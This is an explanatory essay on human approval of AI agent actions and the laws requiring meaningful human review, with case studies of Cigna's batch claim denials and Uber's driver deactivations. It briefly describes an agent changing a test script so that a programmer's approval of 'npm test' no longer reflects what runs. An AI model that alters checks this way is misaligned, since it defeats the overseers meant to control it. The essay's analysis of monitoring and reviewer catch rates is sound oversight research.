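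A payment is routine if it is under $500, matches an order, and goes to an account the company has paid before. When a supplier's bank details change, an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file and updates the record without the agent. A manager sets these limits for everyone, because *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that people who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who answered every request.

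This leaves 13 requests a day, or about seven minutes of review, though the list of payments would take longer to review than a single request. The user who gave the agent its task approves edits and emails, and a colleague in accounts approves payments. Each approval screen shows the original instruction verbatim, the consequence of the action and links to the supporting records. Approval covers only the exact action on the screen, so if the agent later changes the amount or the recipient, it has to request approval again.

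The daily counts are assumptions, so the company should log the agent's actions for a few weeks before relying on them. Some parts of the design have stronger evidence than others.

| Part of the design | Tested or only proposed |
|---|---|
| Free and forbidden actions | Coding agents already use such limits; only proposed for this mix of work |
| Automated reviewer | Tested on coding agents, with very different results; only proposed for office email |
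| Approval screen that states consequences | Tested on 80 people over a short session |
| One list for routine payments | Only proposed; Zhou and colleagues tested when to check, not lists of payments |
| Colleague who approves payments | Only proposed |
| Planted tests | Tested as a measure of airport screeners, and used in experiments with agents; only proposed as a routine check on office staff |

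To measure the catch rate, the software would add one bad request to each reviewer's queue as a test every second working day, at a random time. If one person handled all 13 requests, about 3.7% of the requests they saw would be tests, close to the top of the airport range. A test might be a payment for ten times the amount on the order, or a summary for the auditor that contains full invoice rows. Some tests should copy mistakes the agent has made. If the reviewer approves a test, the software blocks the action and explains what was wrong.

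Suppose the company wants to know whether a reviewer catches 50% of bad requests or 80%. If the tests are equally hard and each result is independent of the others, a reviewer with catch rate *c* catches exactly *k* of *n* tests with probability

[*n*! / (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!)] × *c*^*k* × (1 − *c*)^(*n* − *k*)

The chance of passing is the sum of these probabilities from the pass mark up to *n*.

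| Number of tests | Pass mark | Chance that a 50% reviewer passes | Chance that an 80% reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 67.8% |
| 18 | 13 | 4.8% | 86.7% |
| 28 | 19 | 4.4% | 96.1% |

With 28 tests, the company would misjudge either reviewer less than 5% of the time. At one test every two working days, this would take about 11 weeks. The company needs fewer tests than Buser and colleagues did because it is distinguishing two very different catch rates, not ranking people with similar scores.

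Comparing two approval screens takes more tests, because the catch rate is uncertain for both. The company would need about 39 tests with each screen for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 80%. One reviewer would take more than seven months to complete all 78, while ten reviewers would take about 16 working days. The company might need somewhat more, because one person's answers tend to be alike. It should also put most of the tests where a mistake would do the most harm, since spreading 28 tests over files, email and payments would give each only about nine.

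The company should also measure the false refusal rate by having a colleague check the ordinary requests that each reviewer turns down. The rate from the experiment would mean nearly two mistaken refusals a day. A low catch rate may not be the reviewer's fault. If most reviewers miss the same test, the approval screen probably leaves out something they need, and the company should change the screen before blaming the staff.

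## Laws that require a human decision, and who answers for it

Laws that require a person to take part in a decision are usually meant to protect whoever the decision is about, such as a job applicant or a borrower. They don't cover most permission prompts, but they can apply when an agent rejects an applicant or refuses a loan.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

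Developers must also help overseers stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Because this duty covers only awareness, a developer might meet it with a warning and a training video, even if overseers went on approving as before. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading, but Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors overseers must catch and doesn't require anyone to measure that share.

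Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for automation bias is split unevenly between developers and these organisations. The developer affects how well people review by designing the approval screen, and the organisation does so by setting the workload.

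The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border agencies can be exempt. If each person caught half of the false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch three quarters of them.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Those standards could still require developers to test how well overseers catch mistakes.

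### Article 22 and nominal reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Because the human intervenes after the decision, this is a right of appeal rather than prior approval.

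A company can avoid these limits by having a person make the decision, which creates an incentive to add someone who approves decisions without reviewing them. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that EU data protection authorities rejected this practice in guidelines adopted in 2017, which require meaningful involvement, "not a token review".

The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), went further, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

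The court based its judgment on how much the score determined the outcome, not on whether someone at the bank signed. But a high refusal rate, like a high approval rate, does not prove rubber stamping. A loan officer who read every file carefully might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score if the scores were accurate. The court's reasoning could cover an agent whose recommendations a bank nearly always follows, although the case concerned a score that one company supplied to another.

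Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that a team in Cracow had investigated each case by hand. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had no example of the team talking to a driver before making a final decision. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. Because Uber had to show what its reviewers did, the court could assess the review without knowing what share of errors they caught.

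A later and much larger fine is less informative about nominal review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

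### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

Since February 5, 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed UK organisations to automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

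The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on that phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, reviewers should understand the system, consider the data behind the decision, have authority to change the decision and actually affect the outcome. They should do this for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how they were involved.

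An inspector could check training, authority and timing from a company's documents. Impact is harder to check, and the draft includes no way to measure it. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a manager reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness, but a manager who signed every warning without reading it could produce the same paperwork.

The ICO also rejects occasional spot checks as human involvement, because no person is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. This conflicts with the case for asking people less often. If an automated reviewer decided 95% of loan applications and passed the rest to a person, the 95% would be solely automated, however accurate the reviewer was. Those decisions could still be legal in the UK with safeguards, but in the EU they would need one of Article 22's exceptions.

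The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process in which a reviewer approves every decision without examining it would pass this test, because the reviewer still has the opportunity to reject.

The general test may still change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on November 13, and ministers can define by regulation when human involvement is meaningful. Compliance already looks uneven. After contact with over 30 employers, the ICO found that employers often relied on recruitment software without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

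### Which AI agents these laws reach

| What the agent does | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a test or deletes old code | No | No | No |
| Pays a company's invoice | No | No | No |
| Rejects a job applicant | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, unless a person is meaningfully involved | Same test, but automation is allowed with safeguards |
| Refuses someone a loan | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, unless a person is meaningfully involved | Same test, but automation is allowed with safeguards |

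Most of a programmer's permission prompts belong in the first row, so none of these laws prevented Anthropic from making automated review the default.

Businesses that use agents still have other duties. Heaton (2026) explains in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that a UK business is responsible for how its agent handles personal data, and that the agent's developer mostly isn't. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said in October 2026 that agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

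### Cigna's batch denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used software called PXDX in some of these reviews. The software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial. Former employees said company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

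Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

On this account, the system was designed for doctors to rubber-stamp its output, so their review had not decayed. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built it, said doctors and nurses did not review these claims. He defended PXDX as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and said checking each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

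Nobody has published the share of denials that were wrong, but at least one was. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to check for one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

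Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

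Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs revise them. Claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) went ahead at least in part. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) says that Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was needed. By August 2026 two of the six plaintiffs remained, and both sides were asking for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the remaining plaintiffs could represent other patients or whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

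California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, is stricter. It bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other qualified professional must decide after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation, which they could not do in 1.2 seconds without opening the file.

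The Act sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to measure how many wrongful denials their doctors catch. Federal law also exempts many employer-funded health plans from state insurance rules. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims when Cigna was using PXDX, so stricter wording may achieve little unless regulators inspect how doctors review claims.

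### Green and Elish on the cost of nominal oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. They depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that people can't do this reliably, so adding a reviewer leaves most of the algorithm's faults in place. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, and lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

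Catch rates differed greatly between Anthropic's and Yan's experiments, and better approval screens improved performance. This suggests that how well people oversee depends heavily on the task and the screen, so the claim that they can't do the job is too strong as a general rule. It also supports Green's proposal that agencies should have to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Green would also require public review and approval of that evidence.

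Showing that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder, because it requires knowing whether an agency would have rejected the algorithm without that oversight. Cigna's letters illustrate how it could happen. Patients received denials that software had selected but a doctor had signed, as though each were an individual medical judgement.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human nearest to a failure, such as a reviewer, can take the blame despite having had limited control over the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the human in a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where public accounts emphasised operators' errors although a misleading indicator had helped to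 cause them.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking away from the road and bore some blame, but the job was to watch a machine that rarely needed help, which Bainbridge had described as nearly impossible to do for long.

A programmer who approves `npm test` after an agent has changed the script could be in a similar position, since the prompt doesn't show what the script now does. But the nearest human does not always take the blame. Cigna's patients sued the company instead of the doctors who signed, and the Dutch authority fined Uber. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their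 systems, which are often less able to prevent harm.

### What a named approver adds

Defenders of human approval can reply that a named approver is useful even if that person catches only a small share of errors, because someone has to answer questions about the decision, there is a record to examine, and the affected person knows whom to challenge. The Cigna case offers some support. Van Terheyden suspected from the signed letter that the doctor had taken little care, and reporters used records of each doctor's denials to show how fast the doctors worked. The plaintiffs' claim based on Cigna's promise of a doctor's evaluation also survived when others failed.

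A computer log could provide much of the record without a person. But a promise to review a file has to come from people, and patients can sue over a false one.

Appeals make up for poor review only if enough people use them. If *a* is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and *s* is the share of those appeals that succeed, the share of wrong decisions that someone stops or reverses is

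*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *s*

If 5% of people appeal, as Cigna expected, and half of them succeed, only 2.5% of wrong decisions would be corrected when the reviewer is a rubber stamp. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong decisions, the total would be 15.8%. If half of people appealed and 80% of them succeeded, appeals would correct 40% of wrong decisions even with a rubber stamp. An easy appeal can therefore help more than a poor reviewer, but only when someone notices the harm and it can be reversed.

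Approval can also protect the organisation from blame, just as a judge's signature on a warrant makes a search harder to challenge. To prevent this, the law could bar the organisation from using the approval as a defence and hold it responsible for the workload, the approval screen and the choice of system. Approvers would be responsible only for what they had the information and time to notice.

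### Requiring companies to measure oversight

A law could require companies to show how many mistakes their reviewers catch, by planting test cases or auditing past decisions. At Cigna, independent doctors could have re-examined a random sample of 300 of the 300,000 denials. At 20 minutes each, this would have taken 100 hours, about as long as Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000. If 10% of the sampled denials were wrong, the share of wrong denials among all 300,000 would probably be between about 7% and 14%.

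Companies should also have to report how much human reviewers improve on the machine alone. In Anthropic's test, having testers check the commands that auto mode allowed would have added less than one percentage point to the catch rate. That arrangement would satisfy a rule that only required a human reviewer, but measuring the reviewers' contribution would show that the company needed better reviewers or a better approval screen.

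Few companies will voluntarily measure how often their reviewers catch errors if the result can be used against them. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that finds its reviewers catch almost nothing has produced evidence that its decisions may be solely automated and therefore illegal. Disclosing that result is less risky under UK law, because the company could admit that the decision is automated and provide the required safeguards. In the EU, regulators might need to make measurement compulsory and give companies time to fix poor results before fining them.

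Measurement works best when there are many decisions and independent experts can agree on which were wrong. A small employer that rejects twenty applicants a year can't learn much from its own tests, and experts may disagree about who deserved an interview. For such employers, the law could require the software's developer to test the approval screen on a large group of reviewers before selling it. The standards for Article 14 could include this requirement without any change to the Act. The law would still have to require human review and an appeal as well as measurement, because publishing a catch rate doesn't help the person whose claim the reviewer wrongly denied.
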